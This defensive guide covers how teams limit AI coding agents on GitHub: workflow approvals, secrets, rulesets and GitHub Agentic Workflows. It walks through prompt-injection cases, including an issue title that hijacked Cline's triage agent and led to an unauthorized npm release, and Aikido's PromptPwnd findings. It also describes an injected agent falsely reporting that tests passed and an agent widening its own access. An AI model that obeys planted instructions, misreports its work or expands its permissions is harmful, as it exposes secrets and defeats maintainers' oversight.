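It isn't entirely clear whether workflows on Copilot's pull requests still receive secrets. In the 2025 forum thread *Workflows triggered by github-copilot-agent no longer have access to secrets*, a user compared two runs of the same workflow. The older run's log listed the secret source as "Actions", and the newer run's log listed "None". The user saw the same change in a clean test repository. Someone replied that GitHub had made the change deliberately, but the reply doesn't appear to be official. GitHub still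 warns in its settings guide that unreviewed code from Copilot may gain access to Actions secrets if workflows run without approval. Administrators should assume that it can, and they can check the secret source for their own repository in the "Set up job" part of a run's log.

Under the 2021 rule, human contributors stop needing approval once they no longer count as first-time contributors, but Copilot needs it however many of its pull requests a team has merged. The difference makes sense because a person's record is some evidence about their next contribution, whereas Copilot's record shows very little about whether the issue it just read contained a prompt injection.

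### What to check before approving a run

GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to check the changed files, especially those in .github/workflows/, which contains the workflow files. GitHub gives the same advice for Copilot's pull requests. A workflow that starts on a pull request normally uses the version of its file that the merge would produce, so an agent's edits take effect before anyone merges them. An approver should look for wider token permissions, secrets that the workflow didn't use before, and new events that can start it. In Adnan Khan's 2025 attack, the agent committed a workflow that an outsider could start.

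An approver who checked only that folder would miss the change to scripts/test.sh. The approver also has to look at whatever the workflow executes, including test files, build settings and the list of packages to install. *GitHub actions restrictions*, a 2021 thread on the mailing list of the scientific software project SciPy, mentions a proposal to require approval only when a pull request touches sensitive files, such as the .github folder or shell scripts. The developer who described it doubted that this would block malicious code. The doubt was justified because tests are programs, and an attacker can put the same two commands in any of them.

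Checking whether code is safe to run can still be quicker than reviewing it fully. If the postcode fix wrongly rejects every Irish postcode, running its tests does no harm and will probably reveal the mistake. The approver can leave such mistakes to the reviewers and concentrate on what the code reads, where it sends data and which commands it runs.

Each new push by Copilot needs a new approval. GitHub said in 2021 that a maintainer's approval covered only the current commit, and its guides now say that workflows don't run automatically when Copilot pushes changes to a pull request. Without this rule, an agent influenced by an attacker could push a harmless change first and add malicious commands after the approval.

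A person's push to Copilot's branch may start workflows without approval, because GitHub describes the hold as applying to Copilot's pushes. Suppose Ana corrects a spelling mistake on the branch before anyone has approved its workflows. Her push would probably start the test workflow immediately, and the workflow would run everything on the branch, including Copilot's version of scripts/test.sh. She should therefore read Copilot's changes before she pushes her own.

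Copilot can now push before a pull request exists, and it is not entirely clear whether workflows that start on a push to any branch wait for approval in that case. GitHub's March announcement describes the hold as covering Copilot's pushes in general, but its settings guide mentions only pushes to a pull request. A team with such workflows would be safer trying one in a test repository before relying on the approval.

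Anyone with write access can approve a run, including the person who asked the agent for the work. This matters less than it would for required approvals, because the requester could already reach the secrets by pushing their own workflow. Approval is useful against an agent that has made a mistake or followed a stranger's instructions, but not against the requester.

### Waiting for test results

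GitHub acknowledged in its March announcement that the approval delays finding out whether Copilot's work passes the tests. Suppose Ana assigns an issue at 6:00 p.m. and Copilot pushes a fix at 6:30, but nobody approves the workflow run until 9:00 the next morning. A test fails, and Copilot pushes a correction at 9:30. That run also needs approval, and Ana is in a meeting until 11:00. Although the tests take only ten minutes each time, she doesn't learn that the fix works until 11:10. "Watch and fix" can't repair failed workflows overnight either, because a workflow can't fail until someone has let it run.

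Until June 2026, pull requests that workflows created under the github-actions[bot] account couldn't start CI workflows, and people sometimes merged them untested by accident. GitHub then gave these pull requests the same approval button as Copilot's (*Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*, 2026). Some people may still merge without pressing the button or waiting for the tests, so a repository also needs a rule that blocks merging until the tests have passed.

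The available figures on runs waiting for approval are easy to misread. GitHub's gh-aw project, a tool for running agents in workflows, publishes an automated report on Copilot's work in the project's repository. The *Daily Copilot Agent Session Analysis* (2026) of May 25 found that on four of the previous six days, at least 86% of sessions ended after zero seconds with the status "action_required", which GitHub gives to runs waiting for a person.

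The 50 sessions in the *Daily Copilot Agent Session Analysis* of June 2 were most likely workflow runs rather than separate tasks for the agent, since they all ran on just three branches, with 19 on one and 17 on another. If a repository has five workflows that start on each pull request, a single push by Copilot adds five waiting runs to the total, and one person may be able to release them all at once. The percentages therefore show that waiting runs were common in this project, but not how many tasks they delayed or for how long.

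The reports also show that a team can easily mistake a run awaiting approval for a failed one. The May report recommended checking whether the status was intentional or a configuration mistake. The June report attributed it to approval rules and stated that the agent had not failed. A team that measures Copilot by its share of successful runs should exclude those still awaiting approval.

Maintainers disagreed about the effort from the beginning. In the SciPy thread, one developer found it "tiring" for large projects to click through every pull request and thought GitHub was passing its problem on to them. Another, Ralf, considered the clicking a very small inconvenience in exchange for free CI. His argument is weaker for companies that pay for their CI, and an agent that pushes several corrections to one pull request needs more approvals than most first-time contributors. But these companies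 often have more to lose, because their workflows may hold credentials for their live systems.

### Turning the approval off

Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off "Require approval for workflow runs" in the repository's Copilot settings, which lets workflows run as soon as Copilot pushes. GitHub warns that this may let unreviewed code written by Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets, as happens in the test script example.

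The setting is reasonable for a repository with little to steal. The shop might keep its help pages in a separate repository with no secrets, where the only workflow checks for broken links. The team can restore the pages in a few minutes if Copilot breaks something, and Copilot can fix its own broken links without waiting for approval.

Even if the existing workflows are harmless, an administrator should consider the most powerful workflow that anyone could write in the repository. GitHub tells enterprise owners that developers can set their own token permissions in workflow files. Copilot can edit those files too, so it could give a read-only test workflow permission to write, or add a step that uses the deployment key. The shop can reduce the risk by storing its deployment key in a GitHub environment that only workflows on main can use.

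A developer can also avoid the wait by starting the test workflow with the pull_request_target event, but this is a poor substitute. GitHub added the event so that workflows could do things like label pull requests from forks, which a read-only token doesn't allow. The event runs the workflow and code from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so by default the tests would check the old order form and ignore Copilot's changes. A developer can make the workflow fetch and test Copilot's branch, but then unreviewed code runs with permissions that GitHub intended for trusted code.

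### Tests in the agent's own session

Copilot can often find its mistakes without starting a CI workflow. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, it can build the project and run automated tests and linters (programs that check code for common mistakes) on its own temporary machine. Nobody has to approve these runs, so Copilot can try the postcode fix, see a test fail and correct the code several times before it pushes anything.

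The same scripts/test.sh is less dangerous in the agent's session. It wouldn't find the shop's cloud key, and by default the firewall would block connections to an unknown address. Copilot's token also wouldn't let the script push to release. GitHub can skip approval here because the session normally contains so little worth stealing.

Copilot's firewall doesn't work on a company's own CI machines, so administrators have to turn it off before Copilot can run there. GitHub tells them to restrict the machines' network access themselves. If they don't, a malicious test script might be able to reach the company's internal systems without anyone approving a run.

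Copilot also checks its work with other GitHub tools. Since October 2025, it has used CodeQL to scan its new code for vulnerabilities, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). It also has Copilot code review check the code, and it tries to fix any problems before it finishes the pull request. Repository administrators can turn these checks off to make Copilot faster.

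Ben still needs the CI results. Copilot may not be able to run a test that requires the cloud database, and an agent that has followed a stranger's instructions could claim that tests passed without having run them. A CI workflow gives Ben a result that doesn't depend on what the agent reports, as long as the agent hasn't changed the tests.

### Secrets for the agent

Some tasks require a secret. GitHub explains that Copilot's token normally works only in its own repository, so by default the agent can't download an organization's private packages. If the order form depends on one of these packages, Copilot may be unable to build the form. An administrator can solve this by adding a key for the package registry to the agent's secrets.

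GitHub stores secrets for Copilot cloud agent separately from those for Actions, Codespaces (its online development environments) and Dependabot, which updates dependencies. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, the agent receives only the type called "Agents". Programs that Copilot runs can read these secrets as environment variables, which are named values that the system passes to a program, except for secrets whose names begin with COPILOT_MCP_. GitHub gives those only to the MCP servers that connect Copilot to outside tools.

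Before May 2026, administrators had to enter these secrets one repository at a time. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced the separate type and let organizations share a secret across many repositories, which is convenient when a company's projects all use the same package registry. But if an organization owner chooses "All repositories", agents in public repositories also get the secret, and they may read strangers' issues there. Selecting only the repositories that need the secret is safer.

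GitHub hides the values of secrets in Copilot's session logs, so a colleague who reads a log can't copy a key from it. But a program that Copilot runs can still use the key or send it anywhere the firewall allows. Since no person approves what runs in the session, administrators should assume that unreviewed code can read any Agents secret not covered by the MCP exception. That risk is usually acceptable for a key that can only download packages, but not for one that can deploy the shop.

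### The token in the setup steps

Copilot can work out which packages a project needs, but this is slow and sometimes fails. A team can instead list the steps to run before the agent starts in copilot-setup-steps.yml. The file goes in .github/workflows/ and looks like an ordinary workflow with a single job.

The setup steps use GITHUB_TOKEN, while Copilot gets a separate token for its own work. An enterprise's default permissions for GITHUB_TOKEN therefore apply to the setup steps but not to Copilot's token. The setup file can also set its own permissions. GitHub recommends the lowest that the steps need, and its example allows the job only to read the code. Installing a package can run the package author's code, so giving the setup token write permission would be an unnecessary risk. The setup steps can read Agents secrets but not Actions secrets.

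Copilot can't change its own setup just by editing this file on its branch, because GitHub doesn't use the file for setup until it is on the default branch. But if a team follows GitHub's example, the file also runs as a normal workflow whenever someone changes it, to check that it works. If Copilot edits the file, that run waits for human approval by default. If the approval requirement is turned off, the edited steps would run immediately, with whatever permissions Copilot gave them.

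The setup file is also a bad place for safeguards. If one step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work anyway. Suppose the shop installs its packages in the first step and a tool that blocks commits containing customer data in the second. If the package registry is down, Copilot will work without the tool.

### When Claude or Codex pushes

Whether GitHub holds a workflow for approval depends partly on which credential the agent uses. If automation inside a workflow creates or updates a pull request with GITHUB_TOKEN, the pull request's workflows wait for approval. If it uses a personal access token or a GitHub app's installation token, the workflows run automatically. GitHub's guide describes automation inside workflows, but the same distinction probably applies to agents that push from other companies' servers.

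When Claude Code on the web pushes, Anthropic's proxy adds the GitHub credential of the person who started the session. GitHub would presumably treat the push as that person's and start the repository's CI workflows without human approval. The same should be true of Mistral's cloud agent, which also pushes with the user's token.

This makes auto-fix much faster than Copilot's default setup. When a test fails, Claude can push a correction, get the new result and try again while Ana is asleep. But each attempt runs code that nobody has read, with the workflow's secrets and permissions.

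Anthropic's proxy stops Claude from deleting branches or pushing tags, but it doesn't protect the repository during CI runs. A test script on Claude's branch runs on a CI machine and doesn't go through the proxy, so it could push a tag if the workflow's token can write to the repository. A team that uses Claude should therefore restrict its workflows' tokens as well.

Codex's pushes probably start workflows immediately too, since OpenAI describes the credentials as installation tokens. In ordinary web tasks, though, users apparently had to click a button to turn Codex's changes into a pull request. Claude's usual routine includes a similar click. A user who reads the diff before clicking can catch a malicious test script before any pull request workflow runs. This review can replace GitHub's approval for the first version of the code, but not for corrections that the agent pushes later.

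GitHub (2026) lists Claude and Codex, alongside Copilot, as agents that people can assign to issues on GitHub. Its instructions for workflow approval mention only Copilot, so it's unclear from them whether workflows triggered by the other two also need approval. A team can find out by assigning each agent a harmless change and seeing whether the approval button appears. It should test an agent separately on GitHub and in its maker's own product, because the agent may push with different credentials in each. Agents that run as workflow steps need separate precautions, since they start with the workflow's permissions.

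Public repositories also have some protection that applies no matter who pushes the code. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) began holding workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious, in response to attackers who used stolen credentials to push workflows that steal more credentials. Someone with write access has to approve such a run while logged in to GitHub's website, so an attacker who has only an access token can't approve it. This might catch a malicious workflow that Claude pushed under Ana's name. But GitHub doesn't explain in its announcement how it identifies these runs, and two extra commands in a test script may look less suspicious than a new workflow that collects every secret. Private repositories, where companies usually keep code like the shop's, don't have this protection.

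## Agents in CI workflows that hold broader permissions

A team can also run a coding agent as a step in a CI workflow. Suppose Ana wants each new issue in the shop's repository to get a label such as "payments" or "delivery". She can write a workflow that starts whenever someone opens an issue. The workflow installs Claude Code, which reads the issue and picks a label.

The model may be the same one that Anthropic runs in its own cloud product, but Ana now decides who can start the agent, where it can push and which of the repository's secrets to withhold. GitHub makes these choices for Copilot cloud agent. In her own workflow, Ana may make some of them without noticing. If the workflow starts on every new issue, anyone who can open an issue can start the agent. If the workflow's token can write to the code, the agent may be able to push to any branch that no ruleset protects. Workflow approval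 wouldn't hold this run, because it applies to runs on pull requests and this one starts from an issue.

Secrets are also harder to protect. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a workflow job normally shares one "trust domain", so any program on the machine can read the keys stored in environment variables and configuration files. This suits a fixed script, which does only what its author wrote, but text from a stranger may prompt an agent to search for those keys.

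GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, argues that running coding agents directly in workflows can give them broader permissions than a task needs, according to IT Brief New Zealand. GitHub Next was promoting its own alternative at the time, but incidents affecting other companies' workflows support its argument.

### Aikido's disclosure

In December 2025, the security company Aikido disclosed a vulnerability in workflows that pass text from issues, pull requests or commits to an AI agent. *PromptPwnd*, by Aikido researcher Daelman, lists Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub AI Inference among the tools that teams used this way. According to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*, the agents often had permission to run commands or change the repository, so one malicious issue could make them leak secrets or alter workflows.

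Aikido found the problem at at least five Fortune 500 companies and in Google's Gemini CLI repository, which Google fixed within four days. CyberScoop quotes Daelman describing the attack as "practical, exploitable, and already present". The companies had exposed workflows, but that doesn't mean any of them lost data.

Google could fix only its own repository. Every other team had to correct the workflow it had written, so Aikido also published rules that let code scanners search for the pattern. Four months later, Aonan Guan ran tests and found that the problem persisted in workflows using Anthropic's and Google's tools.

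### The unauthorized Cline release

Cline, which makes a popular AI coding tool, had a workflow much like Ana's. Cline added it on December 21, 2025, to sort incoming issues automatically, according to the company's post-mortem (quoted in skybrian, 2026). According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the workflow ran Claude with permission to execute shell commands and create and edit files, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue.

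Adnan Khan, who had earlier found the timing flaw in Copilot, discovered that an issue's title could carry instructions to the agent. He tested this on a copy of the repository, according to his account in the AI Incident Database. Willison (2026) explains that the issue workflow shared stored files with the nightly release workflow, which had the keys for publishing Cline's software. Someone who took over the issue workflow could therefore tamper with the release workflow, without the agent needing the keys itself.

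Cline was slow to act on Khan's report. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* records a last unanswered email on February 7, 2026. Khan published his findings two days later. Cline merged a fix about 30 minutes after that and deleted the vulnerable workflows.

On February 17, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The token still worked eight days after the fix because deleting the workflows had blocked that route of attack but hadn't revoked credentials that someone might already have copied. The timeline also lists test issues opened on January 31, before Khan went public, by an account identified there as the attacker's.

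The unauthorized version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open source AI agent, without asking the user, but was otherwise the same as the previous release. Cline replaced it after about eight hours and revoked the token. Plushcap's *Post-mortem*, a summary of Cline's account, notes that the company's code editor extensions were unaffected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected than the headline suggests, since one machine can download a package more than once. But the attacker could have put something much more harmful than OpenClaw in the package.

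### Which built-in limits would have helped

GitHub's rule on who can start Copilot would have kept a stranger from starting Cline's agent. It would also have defeated the purpose of the workflow, which was to sort strangers' issues without waiting for a maintainer. If a maintainer had started the agent on each issue, the agent could still have read the malicious title.

Neither a branch limit nor a ruleset on main would have prevented the release. The attacker published directly to npm and didn't have to push anything to Cline's repository, so there was no pull request to mark ready or approve. Both controls would be more useful against the repository changes that Aikido warned about, though an attacker with a leaked key can do damage without committing anything.

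Withholding secrets from the agent would have protected many of the workflows in Aikido's disclosure. It wouldn't have been enough at Cline, because the release workflow held the publishing keys. Cline also needed to keep anything the agent could alter out of that workflow. Ana can reduce the danger in her own workflow by giving the agent only the issue's text and a list of labels, and no shell.

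### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub Next's alternative from the gh-aw project, lets teams run Copilot, Claude, Codex and other agents in GitHub Actions without giving the agent access to credentials that can change the repository. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the general release to October 28, after previews in February and June. The tool is available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans.

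GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent therefore runs with read-only access and can only request changes. After it finishes, a separate job with narrow write permission makes the requested changes, but only of the kinds that the workflow's author declared in advance.

Suppose Ana uses it to have an agent attempt a fix for each new bug report. She writes a Markdown file whose first part sets the events that start the workflow, its permissions and the changes it may make. The only change she allows is opening a pull request. She writes the agent's instructions below that in plain English. She then runs a command that compiles the file into a GitHub Actions workflow, called the lock file, and commits both files to main. According to GitHub, later edits to the instructions take effect on the next run, but she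 must recompile the file to change permissions, so rewording the prompt can't give the agent more access.

### One run, from issue to draft

Ben reports the postcode bug in an issue, which starts the workflow. The first job checks that Ben is allowed to start it. It also cleans up the issue's text, for example by removing control characters and blanking out links to sites that aren't on an approved list.

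A second job then starts the agent inside a container with a firewall. The agent can read the repository and edit its own copy of the code, but its token can't write to GitHub. Separate containers hold the keys for the AI model and for any connected tools. In a public repository, the agent by default sees only content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. The agent corrects the postcode check, commits the fix to its local copy and requests a pull request. The job saves the request along with a patch, a file that lists the changed lines.

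A third job gives the patch, the request and the original instructions to another AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that this agent has no write permission and only reports whether it found a threat. If it did, the run normally ends and nothing reaches the repository. Ana can also have the run wait at this point for a person's approval.

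Only the last job can write to the repository. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how it applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens a pull request. By default, the job opens at most one pull request per run and rejects patches that touch more than 100 files or exceed one megabyte. Pull requests also open as drafts by default, a setting that the workflow's author can change but the agent can't.

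If a malicious issue had persuaded the agent to request an action Ana hadn't declared, such as closing all of Ben's pull requests, the request would have failed. GitHub's *Example* states that the system blocks undeclared actions before they reach GitHub's API. This block doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack, unlike the threat check, which by default uses the same AI engine as the agent and so may share its blind spots. The pull request could still contain a faulty postcode check or Ana's secret discount code, so Ben has to review it.

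Ana could probably give the required approval herself, even though she wrote the agent's instructions, because the workflow normally opens the pull request under the GitHub Actions account. If the shop has blocked GitHub Actions from creating pull requests, the workflow opens an issue with a link to the branch, and a person has to create the pull request.

The new pull request doesn't start the shop's CI workflows by default, but Ana can change this by supplying another token. GitHub's *Triggering CI* warns that using such a token for all pull request operations grants more permissions than using it only to start the tests. The broader use also makes the token's owner the author of the pull request. If Ana used her own token this way, she could no longer approve the pull request, but the tests would run the agent's code before anyone had read it.

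### Writes outside the protection

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports two exceptions: direct write permissions and custom jobs. GitHub confirms both in its FAQ.

A workflow author can give the agent's own job write permission, and the list of declared changes then no longer limits what the agent does with that permission. The compiler's strict mode is on by default and rejects write permissions, so the author presumably has to turn it off first. Someone might do that to get a failing workflow to run and forget to turn it back on.

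The risk of adding a custom job is easier to miss. Suppose Ana writes a job that emails the agent's summary of the day's bugs to customers. The agent still has read-only access, but Ana's job has the mail server password and sends whatever text it receives. GitHub doesn't apply all the checks to this job that it applies to declared changes, so Ana would have to make sure that a malicious bug report couldn't put a fraudulent link in the email.

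Workflow authors can also let an agent make changes that Copilot cloud agent isn't allowed to make, by declaring them. When the product was in preview, GitHub told users that they would control approvals and merges. By November 2026, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* listed approving a waiting workflow run and, as an experimental feature, merging a pull request that has passed certain policy checks. A workflow can also submit approving reviews, although GitHub recommends limiting it to comments. If all of these were declared, an agent might respond to a bug report by writing a fix and merging it into main without human involvement, unless the repository's own rules required a person to take part.

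A workflow's author can let it assign issues to Copilot cloud agent. If the workflow also accepts issues from strangers, a stranger's text could reach Copilot without a maintainer choosing to send it.

Agentic Workflows might not have protected Cline. An agent that sorts strangers' issues has to read them, so the workflow's author would have had to disable the filter that hides outsiders' content. The read-only token and the container would have limited what the agent could do next. But authors can let several workflows share stored files. GitHub warns in its FAQ against sharing them between runs that handle untrusted code and runs on protected branches, and an author who ignored that warning could recreate part of Cline's problem.

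### Compared with pushing to one branch

Copilot cloud agent pushes while it is still working, so if it puts customers' addresses in a test file in a public repository, the addresses become public immediately. Agentic Workflows holds the file back until the agent has finished and the threat check has examined it, though the check could miss the addresses.

Neither design stops a hosting service from building a preview of the unreviewed code on the side branch.

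The one-branch limit also doesn't restrict which files the agent changes on its branch. By default, Agentic Workflows refuses patches to the `.github` folder, files that list dependencies, and files that contain instructions for agents. This would stop an agent from adding a malicious workflow or package. It probably wouldn't stop the two extra commands in `scripts/test.sh`, because ordinary scripts aren't protected.

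These protections make some work harder. An agent can't update a dependency unless the workflow's author relaxes the rule on protected files, and without secrets it can't run the tests that need the shop's cloud database. GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from agents involves "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Copilot can push a correction to the same branch when someone asks, but an agentic workflow has to run again, and its author must have declared that it may push to existing pull requests.

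Each run uses GitHub Actions time and incurs a charge for the model. In an example on the GitHub project's website, six runs of an issue-sorting workflow used a total of $2.57 in AI credits. By default, a run stops at $10 and a workflow at $50 a day. The daily cap is useful if strangers can start the workflow, because otherwise they could run up the bill by opening issues.

GitHub maintains Copilot's one-branch limit, so the team using it can't misconfigure it. Agentic Workflows has cautious defaults, but GitHub lists misconfiguration and overly permissive settings among the ways its security can fail. For example, a workflow author can let the agent push to any open pull request without requiring a specific label or title. The compiler warns about this but still produces the workflow, and the agent could then change a colleague's branch even if nobody invoked it on that pull request.

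Ben should therefore read the lock file when he reviews Ana's workflow, since it shows the permissions each job will actually have. Ana can also first try the workflow in staged mode, which shows the changes it would make without making them.

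## How administrators configure the limits

Administrators can change only some of the limits on Copilot cloud agent. GitHub builds several into the product and documents no setting that removes them. Others are defaults that customers can relax, and customers can also add their own rules.

Enterprise, organization and repository administrators make these choices. An enterprise is a company's overall account on GitHub. It contains organizations, often one for each division, and each organization contains repositories.

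| Type | Limit on Copilot | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only people with write access can start the agent | Nobody, though an automation's creator can accept events from other people |
| Fixed | The agent pushes to one branch in one repository, and never to the default branch | Nobody |
| Fixed | The agent can't approve or merge pull requests | Nobody |
| Fixed | The requester's approval doesn't count | Nobody |
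| Default | The agent is off on Business and Enterprise plans | Enterprise, or organization if the enterprise lets it decide |
| Default | Copilot code review's approvals don't count | Enterprise, then organization, then repository |
| Default | The agent's firewall is on | Repository, unless the organization locks it |
| Default | A person must approve CI workflow runs | Repository |
| Default | Security scans and Copilot code review check the agent's code | Repository |
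| Added | The agent works only in chosen repositories | Organization |
| Added | Automations are off | Organization |
| Added | Merging requires approvals, code-owner review or code scanning results | Enterprise, organization or repository, through rulesets |

### Policies from the enterprise down

For most Copilot features, an enterprise owner can turn the feature on everywhere, turn it off everywhere, or let each organization decide. If the owner turns it on or off, organizations can't override that. For the cloud agent, the owner can also pick individual organizations.

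The owner can choose which organizations get the agent by custom property, a label such as "pilot" that administrators attach to organizations or repositories. GitHub's *Enable Copilot cloud agent via custom properties* (2026) warns that GitHub checks an organization's label only once, when the owner saves the setting. If the owner later removes "pilot" from an organization, the agent stays enabled there.

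Most of these policies apply to people through their Copilot licenses, not to repositories. If the online shop turns the cloud agent off for the whole enterprise, a contractor with write access and a personal Copilot plan can still use the agent on the shop's code. To prevent this, the enterprise owner has to use a separate setting, "Block Copilot cloud agent", which GitHub applies to everyone who works in the enterprise's repositories.

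If two organizations in the same enterprise give a developer a license but set a policy differently, the less restrictive setting usually applies, according to GitHub. An organization that has switched a feature off may therefore have members who can still use it because another organization in the enterprise allows it. If the licenses come from two different enterprises, the more restrictive setting almost always applies.

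In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would put the cloud agent and Copilot Chat on its website and in its mobile app under a single policy. A company that wants its staff to have the chat but not the agent should check whether its settings still separate the two.

### Who controls workflow approval

In its guide for enterprise owners, GitHub asks them to decide whether CI workflows should wait for a person's approval before running on Copilot's pull requests. Repository administrators make the final decision because they can disable the wait, so GitHub suggests telling them in advance which setting the company prefers.

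A GitHub organization can enforce the firewall for all its repositories, and their administrators then can't turn it off. The documentation describes no such lock for workflow approval. The case for one is at least as good, because a workflow's secrets may give access to systems that belong to the whole company. In July, GitHub (2026) extended its enterprise managed settings, a central file of rules for Copilot, to the cloud agent. GitHub's examples of what the file controls include plugins and command prompts, but not workflow approval.

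Repository administrators can include outside collaborators, as GitHub (2025) noted when it restricted what they could install. If the shop makes a contractor an administrator of the payments repository to manage its settings, the contractor can also switch off the approval.

An enterprise that cares about this setting can give the administrator role to fewer people, since developers need only write access to write and review code. It can also keep deployment keys where only workflows on main can use them. If neither is practical, the organization can exclude the repository from the agent's list.

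### Choosing repositories and adding rules

Once a company enables the cloud agent, it works in every repository except those opted out. Organization owners can instead choose no repositories or a selected list. GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent repository access via the API* (2026) introduced an API for maintaining that list, which helps companies with hundreds of repositories. Starting with a selected list is safer because new repositories won't get the agent by default.

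Rulesets can then add requirements in the repositories where the agent works. GitHub suggests giving these repositories a custom property and targeting a ruleset at that property. The shop could label each repository "agent-risk: high" or "agent-risk: low" and write one ruleset for each value, so administrators don't have to copy the rules into every repository.

GitHub recommends considering a ruleset that blocks merging until code scanning results are available. The ruleset can cover all code, whoever wrote it, while Copilot's scan of its own code is optional and doesn't cover code by people or other companies' agents. If code scanning runs as a CI workflow, it also has to wait for workflow approval.

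GitHub also recommends code-owner review for files that can change what an agent does. The shop might give them to its platform team, which looks after shared tools, with these lines in its CODEOWNERS file:

```
/.github/     @shop/platform
AGENTS.md     @shop/platform
CLAUDE.md     @shop/platform
GEMINI.md     @shop/platform
SKILL.md      @shop/platform
.mcp.json     @shop/platform
```

The first line covers the workflow files, the setup steps for Copilot's machine and Copilot's instructions. It also covers the CODEOWNERS file if the organization keeps it in that folder. If that file were not covered, one pull request could remove the platform team as an owner and the next could change a workflow. The other lines cover files that give agents instructions or skills, or that connect them to outside tools.

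A CODEOWNERS file on its own only determines whom GitHub asks for a review. Unless the ruleset also has "Require review from Code Owners" switched on, anyone with write access can merge without the platform team's review.

Code owners only have to review a change before it merges, but edits to workflow files and review instructions can take effect earlier, while the pull request is still open. The platform team can keep a malicious workflow step off main, but only workflow approval stops it from running on the pull request.

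GitHub recommends protecting files such as `.mcp.json`, but says in its governance guide that this isn't the main control on the cloud agent's connections. GitHub's registry of approved MCP servers doesn't apply to the cloud agent either. The administrator has to check those connections in the repository's Copilot settings.

### Rules that block Copilot

Some companies have rules about commit metadata, such as the author's email address or the format of the commit message. If a company accepts only commits from addresses at its own domain, Copilot can't comply because it commits under a different address, so GitHub disables it in that repository. Developers who don't know about an old rule like this may think the agent is broken.

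GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) described how to exempt Copilot from repository rules. Copilot couldn't sign its commits then, but now it can, so a company that exempted it for that reason should remove the exemption.

A bypass actor is a person, team or program that is exempt from a ruleset's rules. Administrators can add Copilot to a ruleset's bypass list, which exempts it from every rule in that ruleset while the rules continue to apply to everyone else. If the shop put its email rule in the same ruleset as its protections for main, adding Copilot to the bypass list so it could use another address would also exempt it from those protections.

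GitHub's fixed limits should still keep Copilot off main in that case. But the shop would then depend entirely on GitHub to maintain them, and GitHub has changed Copilot's push limits before. The shop could avoid this by moving the email rule to a separate ruleset and exempting Copilot only from that ruleset, or by extending the rule to accept Copilot's address, which needs no exemption.

If an exemption is unavoidable, administrators can choose between two types. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes a standard bypass, which someone has to invoke explicitly and which leaves prominent entries in the audit log, and an "exempt" entry, which skips the rules silently. GitHub intends the silent type for trusted programs that make many changes, such as migration tools. A coding agent also makes many changes, but it is a poor candidate because it reads text from strangers. A silent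 exemption would also leave little evidence in the audit log, which GitHub's governance guide advises companies to watch for agents bypassing rulesets.

### App permissions

Whoever installs the GitHub App for another company's agent chooses which repositories the agent can access, so the shop could connect Codex to its documentation but not its payments code.

Repository administrators may be able to change that choice later. They could already install apps that requested only repository-level permissions, unless an organization owner blocked this with a setting added in December 2025. Since October, they can also add their own repositories to an app with organization-level permissions, without asking, if an owner has already approved the app (GitHub, 2026). GitHub reasons that the app gains no further power over the organization. But the app does gain access to another repository's code,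 which may matter more for a coding agent. An organization can keep the list fixed by letting only owners install apps and add repositories.

The same update introduced two narrower permissions. Previously, an app that created repositories needed permission to administer them, which also let it delete them or transfer them to another account. Apps, including agents that set up new projects, can now request `repository_creation` alone, without the power to delete existing repositories. An organization owner still has to approve this permission, repository administration, and any organization-level permission.

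The other permission, `installation_repositories`, lets a program give any app installed in the organization access to a repository, or take that access away. A company could use it in a script that removes every coding agent's access to the payments repository each night. It would be unwise to give this permission to a coding agent, because the agent could then widen its own access or another app's.

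Later that month, GitHub (2026) also began allowing apps to be installed on a whole enterprise, where they can manage enterprise-level rulesets. This permission suits an administrative program that keeps rules consistent, but a coding agent doesn't need it. A prompt injection could cause an agent with this permission to remove the rules meant to contain it.

### Settings for Codex and Claude Code

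Developers can use Claude and Codex through GitHub or through their makers' own products, and each route has separate settings.

On GitHub, an organization owner can switch on either one as a partner agent. GitHub says partner agents can access the same repositories as Copilot cloud agent. The shop therefore can't use this page to give Copilot access to both its payments and documentation repositories but limit Codex to documentation. It would have to use OpenAI's product to limit Codex that way.

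In OpenAI's product, a ChatGPT workspace administrator turns on the GitHub connector and cloud tasks. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* states that cloud access is off by default for Enterprise workspaces. Administrators can grant it by role, so the shop could give it to developers but not to customer support. A separate permission, also off by default, lets members create or edit environments (saved setups for running tasks on a repository) that are shared across the workspace.

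The connector's repository list and each person's GitHub access limit which repositories people can use. Members with cloud access can still create personal environments without the permission for shared environments, so withholding that permission doesn't restrict their choice of repositories. Administrators can also let users turn on internet access for the agent.

In Claude Code, organization owners control access to cloud sessions and can grant it by role if they use custom roles. A company that wants to control which repositories Claude can reach should leave off Quick setup, the setting that lets developers connect GitHub with /web-setup.

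Auto-fix, which lets Claude answer review comments on its own, works only in repositories where someone has installed Anthropic's GitHub App. An administrator can therefore prevent auto-fix in a payments repository, for example, by leaving that repository out of the installation.

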